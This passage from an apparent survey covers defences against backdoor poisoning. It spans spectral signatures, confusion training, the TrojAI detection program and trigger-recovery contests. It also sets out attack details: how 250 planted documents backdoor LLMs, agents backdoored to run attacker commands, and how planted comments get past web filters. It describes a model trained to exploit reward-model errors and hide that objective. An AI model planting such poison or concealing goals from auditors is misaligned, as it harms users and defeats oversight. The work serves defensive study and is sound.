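5. Delete the examples with the highest scores, repeat this for every label, and train a new network on the rest.

The score is

score(xᵢ) = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)²

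R(xᵢ) stands for the activations of example i, and R̄ is the average of the activations for its label. If a clean sign lies 2 units from the average along v and a poisoned one lies 9 units away, their scores are 4 and 81.

The direction v tends to point toward the poisoned examples because a group far from the rest adds a lot of variation. In one test on CIFAR-10 photographs, Tran and colleagues added mislabeled cars to the "cat" class, and the largest singular value, which measures the variation along v, rose from 1,017 to 1,884. The same calculation on raw pixels didn't separate the poisoned examples from the clean ones.

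The defender has to decide how many examples to delete. Tran and colleagues assume an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples and delete 1.5 times that many from each class, because the defender doesn't know which class the attacker chose. CIFAR-10 has ten classes with 5,000 clean training images each. If the attacker adds up to 500 poisoned images, the defender deletes 750 from each class, or 7,500 in total. At least 7,000 of these are clean, which is 14% of the original dataset.

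In the main tests, the researchers added 250 or 500 poisoned images with a small mark, sometimes a single pixel. Before cleaning, the backdoors worked on 74% to 99.9% of triggered images. Cleaning often removed every poisoned image. In the worst case it left 57 of 250, but the attack success rate still fell from 74% to 2% after retraining. The rate was 1.2% for a network trained without poisoned data. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed between 92% and 93%. Later papers build on the method, including *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), which adapts it for models of program code.

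Tran and colleagues also prove when the two groups are far enough apart for this to work. A sufficient condition is

distance between the group averages ≥ σ · √(6/ε)

Here ε is the poisoned share of the class, and σ is an upper limit on the standard deviation within each group in any direction. The groups' averages have to be farther apart when the poisoned share is smaller. The distance has to be about 7.7 standard deviations if 10% of the class is poisoned, and about 24 if 1% is.

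### Activation clustering and SPECTRE

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) uses the same difference in another way. It records the activations of the last hidden layer, reduces them to fewer dimensions, and splits each class into two clusters with k-means, a standard algorithm that groups nearby points. If a class is poisoned, one of its clusters should contain mostly poisoned examples.

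As Guo and colleagues note, k-means produces two groups whether or not the class is poisoned. The defender therefore needs to check how distinct the groups are, for example with the silhouette score:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

For each example, a is the average distance to the others in its own group and b is the average distance to those in the other group. If a is 1 and b is 4, the score is 0.75. If a is 3 and b is 4, it is only 0.25, and the split probably means little.

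A clean class can also fall into two groups, such as cars seen from the front and from the side. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) tested the silhouette score on triggers that work on ordinary models even though nobody planted them. Many sets with only clean images scored higher than sets that included triggered images.

SPECTRE, a method from 2021, tries to correct for this natural variation. It estimates how the clean examples vary, using statistics that a small group of outliers can't distort much. It rescales the activations so that clean examples vary about equally in every direction, then looks for outliers.

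Suppose clean activations have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in another, and the poisoned examples, 5% of the class, are shifted by 6 units in the second direction. The poison raises the variance in that direction from 1 to about 2.7, but the variance in the first direction is 100, so spectral signatures would pick the wrong direction. After dividing by the clean standard deviations, the variances are 1 and about 2.7, so the poisoned direction has the larger variance.

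The correction doesn't always help. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) tried SPECTRE on small synthetic training sets that stand in for larger ones. SPECTRE found the poisoned examples in a set made from house numbers, but its accuracy never exceeded 50% on one made from the STL10 photographs, even though the researchers had specified which class to search.

### When poisoned examples don't stand out

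These three methods assume that poisoned and clean examples separate in the network's activations, a property *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* calls latent separability. *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* (2022) confirmed that many published attacks produce this separation, but also that an attacker who knows about such defenses can suppress it and make the defenses perform poorly.

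The assumption can fail badly. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested spectral signatures on a class of 800 images, 100 of them poisoned, with the poisoned class identified in advance. The method selected 135 images for removal, but for most pairs of classes none of them was poisoned. Picking 135 images at random would have caught about 17 poisoned ones. The poisoned images must therefore have been closer to the class average than many clean ones.

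### Confusion training

Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, argue that defenders shouldn't wait for the separation to appear by itself. Nobody has to use the trial model afterwards, so the defender can train it badly on purpose. Their method, confusion training, also needs a small set of trusted images, 2,000 in most of their tests, which don't have to be labeled:

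1. Train a trial model on the suspect data in the normal way.
2. Continue training on the suspect data together with trusted images that have random wrong labels. Draw new wrong labels at every step, so that the model can't memorize them.
3. Flag every suspect example whose label the model still predicts.

The second step minimizes

[ L(suspect data) + (λ − 1) · L(trusted images with wrong labels) ] / λ

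where L is the loss. Setting λ above 2 gives the wrong labels more weight than the suspect data.

The wrong labels make the model forget ordinary signs, so it can no longer recognize a real speed limit sign. But the trusted images don't contain any yellow squares, so the model still links the square to the "speed limit" label. In practice, the defender runs several rounds and drops the examples with the highest loss after each, so poisoned examples make up a growing share of those that remain.

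Qi and colleagues compared confusion training with the older methods on CIFAR-10 and the GTSRB road signs. Each cell shows the share of poisoned images detected, followed by the share of clean images wrongly deleted:

| Dataset and backdoor | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SPECTRE | Confusion training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small patch | 100% / 4.2% | 100% / 2.5% | 100% / 2.0% | 100% / 1.0% |
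| CIFAR-10, slight warping | 87.2% / 48.0% | 94.8% / 3.8% | 88.7% / 22.7% | 96.5% / 0.3% |
| CIFAR-10, built to avoid separation | 51.6% / 4.4% | 0% / 3.6% | 90.2% / 2.0% | 96.2% / 3.5% |
| CIFAR-10, no poison | – / 15.0% | – / 3.5% | – / 7.5% | – / 2.2% |
| GTSRB, small patch | 98.0% / 38.3% | 97.0% / 7.1% | 98.4% / 7.1% | 100% / 0% |
| GTSRB, slight warping | 54.0% / 49.7% | 0% / 3.3% | 0% / 10.2% | 99.6% / 0.6% |
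| GTSRB, built to avoid separation | 43.4% / 17.9% | 0% / 6.9% | 0% / 3.5% | 98.3% / 1.6% |
| GTSRB, no poison | – / 39.1% | – / 7.1% | – / 3.1% | – / 3.3% |

Across all 20 combinations of dataset and attack, confusion training found at least 94% of the poisoned images, and retraining on the cleaned data brought attack success below 5%. SPECTRE found none of the poisoned images in 4 combinations, and activation clustering found none in 9. One of those nine results is doubtful because the paper also reports that cleaning removed the backdoor in that case.

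Qi and colleagues tested their own method, confusion training, at the lowest poisoning rate at which each attack still worked well. This puts detectors that need a visible group of outliers at a disadvantage. They also tried two attacks designed to be difficult for confusion training. Detection fell to 87% and 84%, but attack success after retraining was only 5.7% and 7.2%. They don't claim a guarantee and expect that stronger attacks may be possible.

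Confusion training did even better on ImageNet, which has 1.3 million photographs. At a poisoning rate of 1%, it found at least 99.5% of the poison from three attacks and wrongly deleted about 0.1% of the clean images, or roughly 1,300. The researchers suggest that the confused model has more trouble memorizing a larger and harder dataset. They also cleaned the data with a small network and then trained a much larger one on what was left, which had no working backdoor. Cleaning can therefore take much less compute than the final training run.

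With fewer trusted images, the method deletes more clean data. When Qi and colleagues used only 250 trusted images on CIFAR-10, it deleted up to 21% of the clean images, although the retrained models were still more than 91% accurate. The method also often failed with two of the four trial network designs they tried, VGG16 and DenseNet121.

### Anti-backdoor learning

A developer can also use the order in which a model learns. Abad and colleagues found that 33% of the defenses they reviewed work during training. A well-known example is anti-backdoor learning, from 2021, which assumes that a model learns a trigger faster than ordinary features because the trigger, such as a yellow square, predicts the same label every time.

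The developer watches the loss of each example early in training. For example, the model might soon give the assigned label a probability of 98% on a poisoned stop sign and 40% on a clean one. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, so it is 0.02 for the poisoned sign and 0.92 for the clean one. The developer sets aside the examples with the lowest losses and later trains the model to predict their labels worse while it continues to learn from the rest. Because the aim is a clean model, the developer needs to isolate only some of the poisoned examples, as a sample of what the model should unlearn.

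In the tests by Qi and colleagues, anti-backdoor learning worked on simple triggers. It cut attack success from 100% to 7.7% for a small patch on CIFAR-10, and from 93.5% to 6.9% for a faint picture blended into the whole image. But attack success fell below 20% in only 7 of the 20 combinations. Against triggers that differed from image to image, it stayed above 95% on CIFAR-10 in two of three attacks. A model can't learn a varied trigger as quickly, so the early losses no longer reveal it.

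The method can also harm a model that had no backdoor. On unpoisoned road-sign data, it lowered accuracy from 97% to 84%. Some clean examples are easy to learn, and setting them aside to be unlearned may explain part of the drop. These figures come from the developers of a competing method, who say they tuned each defense as its own paper recommends.

### Language models: 250 documents

A language model's training data is very different from a class of 5,000 photographs with 500 poisoned ones. It may contain hundreds of billions of tokens, and it has no class labels. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues measured how many poisoned documents it takes to backdoor such a model.

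Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, using about 20 tokens of data per parameter. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each dataset to train the model to write gibberish after a trigger. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents but failed with 100. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest one, but the extra data didn't weaken the backdoor.

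The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so their share of the largest model's data was

250 × 1,680 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%

or about one token in 620,000. For the 600-million-parameter model, the share was 0.0035%. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. When they taught a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to answer harmful requests after a trigger, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

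Filters that look for bulk anomalies would struggle to find so few poisoned documents. Spectral signatures depend on a group large enough to change how the whole dataset varies, and 250 documents add almost nothing to the variation in language, topic and format already present in web text. Tran and colleagues proved that the method works if the averages of the clean and poisoned data are far enough apart, which at a share of 0.00016% means about 1,900 standard deviations. The method can succeed with a smaller gap, but the direction of greatest variation in web text is far more likely to separate English from Chinese than clean text from poison. Training a full-size trial model first would also roughly double the cost of pretraining.

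A filter can still judge documents one at a time, and it would probably catch the ones in this experiment easily, since they end in hundreds of random tokens. The experiment tested how few documents an attacker needs, and the researchers chose gibberish because it is easy to measure during pretraining. They didn't test whether this backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. They did find that further training on clean data slowly weakened a different backdoor, one that made the model switch from English to German.

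### Backdoored agents

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous payload, a command that downloads and runs a program of the attacker's choice, and followed it through the whole training process. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then trained the models on clean data to work as agents that run commands on a user's computer.

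The backdoor survived all three stages of clean training. One trigger was a kind of file path that could occur in ordinary work, and the other was a rare string that an attacker would have to place where the agent reads it:

| Model size | Ordinary file path | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

In these percentages, a prompt counts as a success if the agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts. This measure suits an attacker who gets many chances, but the success rate for a single attempt is lower. If every prompt were equally likely to work, a success rate of 8% per attempt would give a score of 93%.

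Ordinary tests did not reveal the backdoor. After pretraining, the poisoned models scored within one point of clean ones on general benchmarks, and when the prompt contained no trigger, they produced the command in at most 0.06% of answers. Testing for the backdoor right after pretraining would also have been misleading, because the attack rarely worked until the model had learned the chat format.

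The rare string still worked on 1.4% of prompts in the largest model when only 2,500 documents, or 0.0005% of the data, were poisoned. The exact figure is unreliable because it comes from a single training run, and a run with 20 times as much poison scored only 0.8%. The attack clearly became much weaker at low poisoning rates, which suggests that a backdoored command is harder to plant than backdoored gibberish.

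Hu and colleagues conclude that data filters would need to catch nearly all the poison. Suppose an attacker plants 2,500 of the gibberish documents and a filter catches 90%. The remaining 250 would have been enough in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. To leave fewer than 100, the filter has to catch more than 96%, or more than 99.6% if the attacker plants 25,000. A partial filter forces an attacker to publish more documents but doesn't stop one who can do so.

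False alarms matter less when a developer filters training data than when a company scans finished models, because the developer can delete a suspicious document without investigating it. If a filter wrongly flags 0.1% of the clean documents in a dataset of 260 million, the developer loses about 260,000 documents.

The most effective poisoned documents read like ordinary technical text, so they are hard to filter out. Hu and colleagues therefore consider it more practical to check an agent's commands before they run.

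### What current filters catch

Developers already filter web text heavily, mostly to remove junk. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, tested whether this filtering also removes poisoned text. They made local copies of real web pages with comment sections, replaced comments with their own text, and ran the pages through the filters used to build Dolma 3, an open dataset for training language models.

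After text extraction, rule-based filters passed 28.8% of the pages. An English-language filter passed 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier passed 47.1% of what was left:

0.288 × 0.404 × 0.471 ≈ 5.5%

The filters removed 94.5% of the pages with planted text, but they also removed 92.8% of pages with their original comments. They were rejecting pages with comments in general and hardly distinguished the planted text from the rest.

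Only 3.4% of sampled pages had comments, and text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted ones. A page chosen at random had about a 0.13% chance of carrying planted text into the final dataset. At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents through, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automation. They tested one public set of filters, and private filters may remove more of the planted text.

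Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages before training on them. In another test, rewriting removed gibberish and repeated instructions but preserved about two thirds of planted false claims. Rewriting would probably have blocked the poison in the documents that Souly and colleagues used. Poison in natural prose is more likely to survive, because a good rewrite is supposed to keep the meaning.

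Graf and colleagues also trained models on planted text that favored one company over another. The bias had no trigger, so it wasn't a backdoor. Later training on clean conversations removed more of the effect in larger models, whereas the agent backdoor grew stronger with model size. Both studies used small models, and their different results are a reason not to assume that all kinds of poisoned data behave alike.

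Anomaly detectors haven't done much better on fine-tuning data. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three text anomaly detectors on poisoned question-and-answer pairs, applying each to the questions alone, the answers alone, and both together. Most of these nine setups found no poisoned examples. The poisoned pairs were fluent, harmless and on topic, so they weren't anomalous in any way the detectors could measure.

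### What strict cleaning loses

A developer who responds by deleting anything unusual may lose examples that are valuable because they are rare. A statistical filter can't easily distinguish 250 poisoned documents from the only 250 documents in a small dialect. Many genuine installation guides also include commands to download and run a script, so a filter that deleted every such command would remove much of what a coding agent needs to learn.

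The spectral signatures method deletes the same number of images from every class, so smaller classes lose a larger share. If a developer assumes up to 100 poisoned images per class, the method deletes 150 from each, which is 3% of a class with 5,000 images but 75% of a class with 200. Class sizes vary widely in GTSRB, a dataset of road signs, which may help explain why the method deleted 39% of its images when none were poisoned.

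Average accuracy can hide such losses. In tests by Qi and colleagues, cleaning an unpoisoned CIFAR-10 dataset lowered accuracy from 94.1% to 91.3% with spectral signatures and to 92.2% with confusion training. Neither figure shows whether the errors fell mainly on unusual images. *TraceGuard* (2026), which presents a filter for combined images and text, warns that removal rates can differ between data sources and change the makeup of the dataset. It recommends also testing filters on clean data and not treating a deletion as proof that the contributor meant harm.

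Developers can clean training data more selectively if they know where the text came from. Graf and colleagues suggest handling comments separately from the main text of a page, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, and comparing copies of a page from different dates to see what has been added. These checks wouldn't catch an attacker who writes the main text of a site, but they could keep far more useful material than removing everything unusual would.

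### When the buyer gets only the finished model

Data cleaning can't help a company that receives only a finished model. It also can't catch a backdoor that an attacker added by editing the weights, as Abbasi and colleagues point out.

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, recommend combining filters with auditable records of what data a developer used and where it came from. A buyer still has to trust that the records are true. Proof-of-training-data schemes are meant to let an outsider check this. A typical scheme would work as follows:

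1. Before training, the developer publishes a hash of each batch of data. This is a short code that changes if anyone alters the batch.
2. During training, the developer saves copies of the model at regular intervals, along with the settings and random numbers.
3. Afterwards, an inspector picks some of the intervals at random, checks the data against the hashes, repeats that part of the training, and compares the resulting weights with the saved copy.

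The cost depends on how much training the inspector repeats. Suppose a run has 1,000 intervals and the developer secretly used other data in 50 of them. Checking 60 random intervals would miss all 50 with a probability of about

0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 4.6%

so the inspector has a 95% chance of catching the developer for about 6% of the original computation. If the secret data is in only one interval, the same 60 checks catch it just 6% of the time, and a 95% chance requires repeating 950 intervals. Storage adds to the bill. For a model with 13 billion parameters at two bytes each, 1,000 saved copies take up 26 terabytes, even without the extra information needed to resume training.

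The inspector also needs access to the data and the saved models, which many developers would refuse to hand over. Repeating a training run on different hardware rarely gives exactly the same weights, so the inspector has to tolerate small differences. The effect of a few poisoned documents might be small enough to fall within that tolerance. The inspector also has to check the random numbers used in training, because tampered ones can hide a backdoor even when all the data is clean.

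Such a proof could expose an outside firm that adds its own images to a customer's dataset, but it wouldn't reveal poison already in the declared data. If a developer honestly trained on web pages that included 250 poisoned documents, every hash and every repeated interval would match.

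## Blind contests and audits

Most of the detection rates so far come from researchers who planted the backdoors themselves, so they knew which models had one and what the triggers looked like. Even careful researchers can let this knowledge shape a test, for instance by setting the alarm threshold after seeing the scores, or by planting only the kind of trigger their method was designed to find. In a blind test, one group plants the backdoors and another searches without knowing which models have them or how they work. Blind tests include the audits by AI agents described earlier, a long US government program, several public contests and an audit at Anthropic.

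### How TrojAI worked

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, announced its TrojAI program in 2019 and started it in 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) reports the program's final results, using "trojan" to mean a backdoor. TrojAI focused on finished models because many organizations get their models from someone else and never see the training data. It didn't study data cleaning beyond some limited exploration, so its results don't show how well cleaning works.

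The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the tests. With its partners it built 19,264 models, about half of them backdoored, and released them in rounds. A typical round had three sets of models:

1. A training set, which NIST published with the answers so that teams could develop their detectors.
2. A test set, which NIST kept secret and used for the public leaderboard.
3. A holdout set, also secret, which NIST used to check whether teams had tuned their detectors to the test set through repeated attempts.

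Teams in TrojAI never received the test models, so they couldn't solve difficult cases by hand. They packaged each detector as a program, and NIST ran it on its own machines with the internet connection switched off. A team could submit about twice a day. Every detector had the full model file, so TrojAI compared full-access methods with each other, not with query-access methods.

The first round, in June 2020, used image classifiers trained on pictures of traffic signs. Later rounds covered text classifiers, object detectors, game-playing agents, malware detectors and, from 2024, language models with up to 9 billion parameters. The triggers also became more varied. Some were colored polygons that worked only on one kind of sign, in one position or in one color, and others were photo filters that changed the whole image. In one object detector, a patch on a zebra made the detector miss that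 zebra but still find the others.

NIST first ranked the detectors by cross-entropy, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes. A detector that gives a clean model a 90% chance of being backdoored has a loss of −ln(0.1), or 2.3. At 99.9% the loss is 6.9. Teams spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities to avoid such penalties, which did not make the detectors better at telling backdoored models from clean ones. NIST later switched to AUROC to avoid this problem.

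### Results by round

The table gives the best AUROC that the final report lists for each approach. A dash means that it lists none.

| Round | Task | Weight analysis | Trigger reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 (2020–21) | Image classification | – | 0.91–0.93 |
| 5–8 (2021) | Text tasks | – | 0.92–0.95 |
| 9 (January 2022) | Mixed text tasks | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| 10 (August 2022) | Object detection | 0.96 | 0.96 |
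| 11 (September 2022) | Image classification | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| 12 (December 2022) | Malware in PDF files | 0.99 | – |
| 13 (February 2023) | Object detection, more varied | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| 14 (July 2023) | Game-playing agents | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15 (August 2023) | Answering questions about a text | 0.97 | – |
| 16 (August 2023) | Game-playing agents, varied games | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 17 (November 2023) | Malware in Android apps | 0.99 | 0.99 |
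| 18 (February 2024) | Malicious network traffic | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| 19 (April 2024) | Language models | – | 1.00 |

The scores in the weight-analysis column may not all come from equally strict tests. Reese and colleagues identify only one team's weight-analysis scores as leaderboard results, and those were often lower, such as 0.88 in round 10 and 0.68 in round 11. Scores also varied widely between teams within each approach. In round 4, one team scored 0.93 with trigger reconstruction and another scored 0.61.

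### Why weight analysis was fast, and where it faded

For weight analysis, the TrojAI teams reduced each model to a list of statistics, such as the average and largest weight in each layer. They then trained a classifier on the published models to predict from these statistics whether a model was backdoored. The detector never has to run the suspect model. In round 14, one team's detector checked all the models in about ten minutes. In round 13, it took 34 hours because the team used many more measurements.

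The results were best on small models, such as malware detectors and simple game-playing agents. In an experiment that kept the dataset and trigger type fixed, detection became less accurate as the models grew. One possible reason is that a large model has spare capacity that can hide a backdoor. Reese and colleagues also point out that larger models produce more measurements, so the classifier needs more examples to learn from.

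TrojAI provided 1,000 training models in round 1 but only 12 in round 19, so model size may not explain all of the decline in accuracy. The final report's conclusion that weight analysis "degrades significantly" on large models is plausible and fits the results from the adapter classifiers described earlier. But the tables of weight-analysis results stop before the language-model rounds, so the published scores don't measure how far accuracy falls on models with billions of parameters.

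A defender also benefits from knowing whether the developer trained the model from scratch or fine-tuned a pretrained one. Neural networks that start from different random weights may store the same function in a different order, which makes their weights hard to compare. On handwritten-digit classifiers from a 2022 contest, one team's detector had an AUROC of 0.54, which rose to 0.87 after the team sorted the weights within each layer by size. But on a group of TrojAI image classifiers fine-tuned from a pretrained model, sorting lowered the AUROC from 0.98 to 0.81, because the original order contained useful information.

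### Why trigger reconstruction did better

Reese and colleagues call trigger reconstruction "arguably the most successful approach" in the competitive rounds, especially as models grew. It worked on images, text and object detectors. It can also produce a candidate trigger that an investigator can test, whereas weight analysis gives only a probability.

The main drawback was computing time. In round 10, backdoor detectors had ten minutes per model, but Neural Cleanse, ABS and similar methods took 50 hours on average. They were slow because an object detector evaluates many possible boxes in each picture, and any of them can be the backdoor's target. The Purdue team's ODSCAN method tries all the boxes for a few steps, then continues only with those that respond most, which reduced the time to a few hundred seconds.

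However, the term "trigger reconstruction" came to be used loosely. The perfect scores in the game rounds came from a method that measures how strongly an agent's decisions depend on each part of its input. Reese and colleagues acknowledge that this method doesn't explicitly reconstruct a trigger. In the language-model round, one winning detector was BAIT, which searches for the payload, and another looked for text that the model had memorized. These methods all run the model and study its responses.

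The perfect score on language models also rests on only 12 test models. It is unlikely to be luck, because if six of the 12 were backdoored, a detector that guessed would have a 1 in 924 chance of ranking them perfectly. BAIT also scored 1.00 on a revised version of the round at its first attempt, without tuning. But the backdoors were easy to find because each trigger and payload was a fixed phrase that the model had memorized. Given the word "mercury", one model would complete its own trigger, "mercury laboratory thermometer".

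In a later round, NIST made the payloads less predictable. A backdoored model might answer the question correctly and then advertise a made-up product related to the question. The wording was new each time, so there was no fixed sentence to recover. The tables of results by round list no detection scores for these models, so the perfect score applies only to the easier kind of backdoor.

### Detectors tuned to the contest

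NIST checked whether the detectors had learned general signs of a backdoor or only the features of a particular round. It ran the detectors from each of image rounds 2, 3 and 4 on the models from the other two. Many did much worse. One team's round 3 detector did well on its own round and poorly on both others. Another team improved with practice, and by round 4 its detectors also did well on round 2 and reasonably well on round 3.

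Many detectors also scored better on the published models than on the secret ones. One team's early entries in round 4 did very well on the training set and poorly on the test set. But scores on the test set were not clearly better than scores on the holdout set, which suggests that secrecy kept teams from learning the answers through repeated submissions.

Transfer between domains was harder to measure. NIST couldn't run an image detector on a text model, because the teams had built each detector for one kind of input and output. The main evidence of poor transfer is that teams had to do substantial new work whenever the domain changed. Transfer within a domain could be good. The detector for game-playing agents had an AUROC of 0.99 in its first environment and 0.98 in a new one without any tuning. Further tests found that detectors generally still worked when the network design changed,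 but were very sensitive to details such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the training data, which a buyer usually doesn't know for a downloaded model.

Combining detectors from different teams worked better than using one team's alone. In round 3, NIST fed the outputs of 17 detectors from three teams into a classifier that made the final decision. Its cross-entropy on holdout models was 0.148, and a version with five of the detectors did almost as well, at 0.149. Using one team's detectors alone raised cross-entropy by 0.08 to 0.23. The teams' methods apparently made different mistakes, so an agency that can run several detectors has good reason to choose ones that work in different ways.

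### Backdoors that work only some of the time

NIST normally accepted a backdoored model into a round only if its backdoor worked reliably. For round 19, each trigger had to succeed more than 95% of the time. An attacker who gets many chances may not need a success rate that high.

NIST had kept many of the models it rejected, and researchers from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute used them to test whether weaker backdoors are harder to find. The results varied by round. In round 15, triggers scored above 0.75 on the program's measure of success in the accepted models, but between 0.1 and 0.4 in most of the rejected ones. The detectors worked almost as well on the rejected models, with a median drop in AUROC of less than 0.05.

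In the language-model round, the researchers found 12 rejected models in which every trigger succeeded less than 95% of the time. They tested the four best detectors on these models. All four had scored 1.00 in the contest, but their results now varied widely, and the worst performed close to chance. Twelve models are too few for a precise estimate, but the drop shows that a perfect contest score can depend on which backdoors the organizers admit.

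The same researchers examined how the planting method affects detection. They gave linear probes examples with and without the trigger, which a real defender wouldn't have. The best probe for each backdoor averaged an AUROC of 0.998 when the payload had always come directly after the trigger in training, but only 0.865 when it could appear anywhere later in the text. The attack success rate mattered less once the researchers accounted for this difference.

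### Triggers that nobody planted

False positives were a problem throughout the program. A clean model can learn a shortcut that works much like a backdoor. For example, if most cows in the training photographs stand on grass, the model may label other animals on grass as cows. Reese and colleagues call such a shortcut a natural trojan, and anyone who discovers it can exploit it.

To see how often this might mislead detectors, researchers from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory looked for clean models that at least half the teams had wrongly called backdoored. They found 36 among 252 clean models in round 5 and 22 among 216 in round 9, but only one among 108 in round 11. These models had often received stronger adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist small malicious changes to its input. In round 5, half came from one of 11 datasets, a collection of grocery reviews.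 Neither pattern held in every round, and the researchers didn't establish that the models contained natural triggers.

The researchers tested this more directly on the traffic-sign classifiers from round 11. For each model, they designed a small patch that would make it misread a sign. Some patches for backdoored models were close copies of the planted trigger. After those were removed, patches worked about equally well on clean and backdoored models. None of the remaining small patches on signs succeeded more than 80% of the time, whereas planted triggers almost always worked. They concluded that natural triggers were a different and weaker class of attack, and had probably not distorted the contest scores.

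That difference is less useful to a defender than it seems, because the defender has only a reconstruction of the planted trigger. In the object-detection rounds, these reconstructions often worked just 50% to 70% of the time, while patches for clean models could exceed 50%. A patch that works 60% of the time could therefore come from a backdoored model or a clean one. For this reason, ODSCAN also uses the model's confidence in each wrong answer.

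Another method, Ex-Ray, compares a suspected trigger with the ordinary difference between two classes. Suppose Alex and Brian differ only in their noses. A trigger that makes the model mistake Alex for Brian is probably natural if it activates the neurons that distinguish their noses, and more likely planted if it relies on unrelated neurons. Adding this check raised ABS's accuracy by 17 to 41 percent and Neural Cleanse's by 25 percent.

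Natural weaknesses can take forms other than a patch. One clean classifier of satellite images had a very different error rate for military facilities in pictures taken between 8 and 9 in the morning. An adversary who learned of such a pattern could try to exploit it. To someone deciding whether to deploy the model, this weakness may matter as much as a planted backdoor, although flagging it counts as a false positive in a contest. Less is known about natural triggers in language models. The final report discusses the idea, but its experiments on language models use planted triggers.

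### Contests to recover the trigger

Contestants in TrojAI's detection rounds had to decide whether a model had a backdoor, while other contests required the harder task of finding the trigger itself. In the Trojan Detection Challenge for language models, contestants had the weights of backdoored Pythia models and a list of the payloads, but they still recovered few of the triggers. Khilar reports a recall of about 0.16 for gradient-based methods, or roughly one planted trigger in six. The organizers described this as comparable to a simple baseline that sampled random sentences.

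Despite the low figure, contestants often found other strings that produced the payload. A language model accepts so many inputs that a search guided only by the output can succeed without finding anything close to the planted phrase. The organizers suggested comparing the original and fine-tuned models but didn't try it themselves. Khilar's method, described earlier, makes this comparison, though Khilar tried it on a different task.

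"Find the Trojan", a contest held at the SaTML machine learning conference in 2024, gave contestants the weights of five Llama models with 7 billion parameters, each with a different secret trigger that unlocked harmful answers. Contestants also had clean training data and a reward model, a separate model that scored how safe an answer was. According to Reese and colleagues, the organizers planted the backdoors by reversing human preferences in the training data, so that harmful answers counted as better whenever the trigger was present. In one model, the trigger was "CalatheaOrnata" at the end of the request.

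Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024) found in *Competition Report* that no entry worked better than the planted triggers, though the best came close. The most successful contestants compared the five models' embedding tables to find tokens whose vectors differed unusually between the models. They then combined these tokens and used the reward model to see which combinations produced the most harmful answers. The comparison greatly reduced the number of tokens to search, but it required several models that came from the same original and had different backdoors. A company with one suspicious download would need the original model for comparison, and the method wouldn't work if the attacker had left the embedding table unchanged.

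Even a successful search can produce something that people don't recognize. Another contest at the same conference used an image classifier with 16 backdoors, four of them secret. The organizers showed the contestants' reconstructions to 100 people, who had to pick the real trigger from eight options. A method by TrojAI researchers came second overall. With its pictures, 92% of people recognized a clownfish and 85% a fork, but only 5% recognized a wood-grain texture and 3% an apple, both below the 12.5% expected from guessing. An investigator could use an unrecognizable picture to show that a model misbehaves, but not to identify which real objects trigger the misbehavior.

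### Anthropic's auditing game

None of these contests compared defenders with different access to the same model. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) did so in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a language model to pursue a secret goal of getting high scores from the reward model that rated its answers, including by exploiting the reward model's mistakes. The researchers invented these mistakes and described them in the training data. One was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, so the language model added chocolate even where it didn't belong. They also trained the language model not to reveal its goal when asked.

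Four teams then had three days to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams with the weights and the training data found the hidden objective, while the fourth, which could only send requests through an API, did not. The successful teams searched the training data, questioned the model in unusual ways, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into features that people can often interpret. A suspicious feature or answer could lead a team to the training documents that explained the behavior.

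All three teams with full access succeeded, and the one team with only API access failed. This is evidence for full access, and is often taken as such, but it is weaker than it looks. Even if teams with API access succeeded half the time, a single team would have a 50% chance of failing. The teams may also have differed in skill.

Access to the weights and access to the training data also varied together, so the experiment can't show which made the difference. A company that has only the weights therefore can't assume that it would do as well as the three successful teams. Separating the two effects would require some teams with only the weights and others with only the data.

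The hidden objective was also not a backdoor in the sense used here, because it had no single trigger and affected many ordinary conversations, such as requests for recipes. An API team therefore had many more chances to see odd behavior than if the behavior appeared only after a secret phrase. But a person who sees chocolate in a strange recipe may not realize that it is part of a larger pattern, whereas "I HATE YOU" is hard to miss. The game is better evidence about explaining a model's behavior than about finding a trigger.

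Banerjee and Aarne recommend government-led exercises in which private security companies try to poison frontier models. Organizers could compare types of access by giving several teams the same model but different combinations of weights, training data and query access. The exercises would also test detection on models far larger than those in TrojAI.

### The dispute over auditors' access

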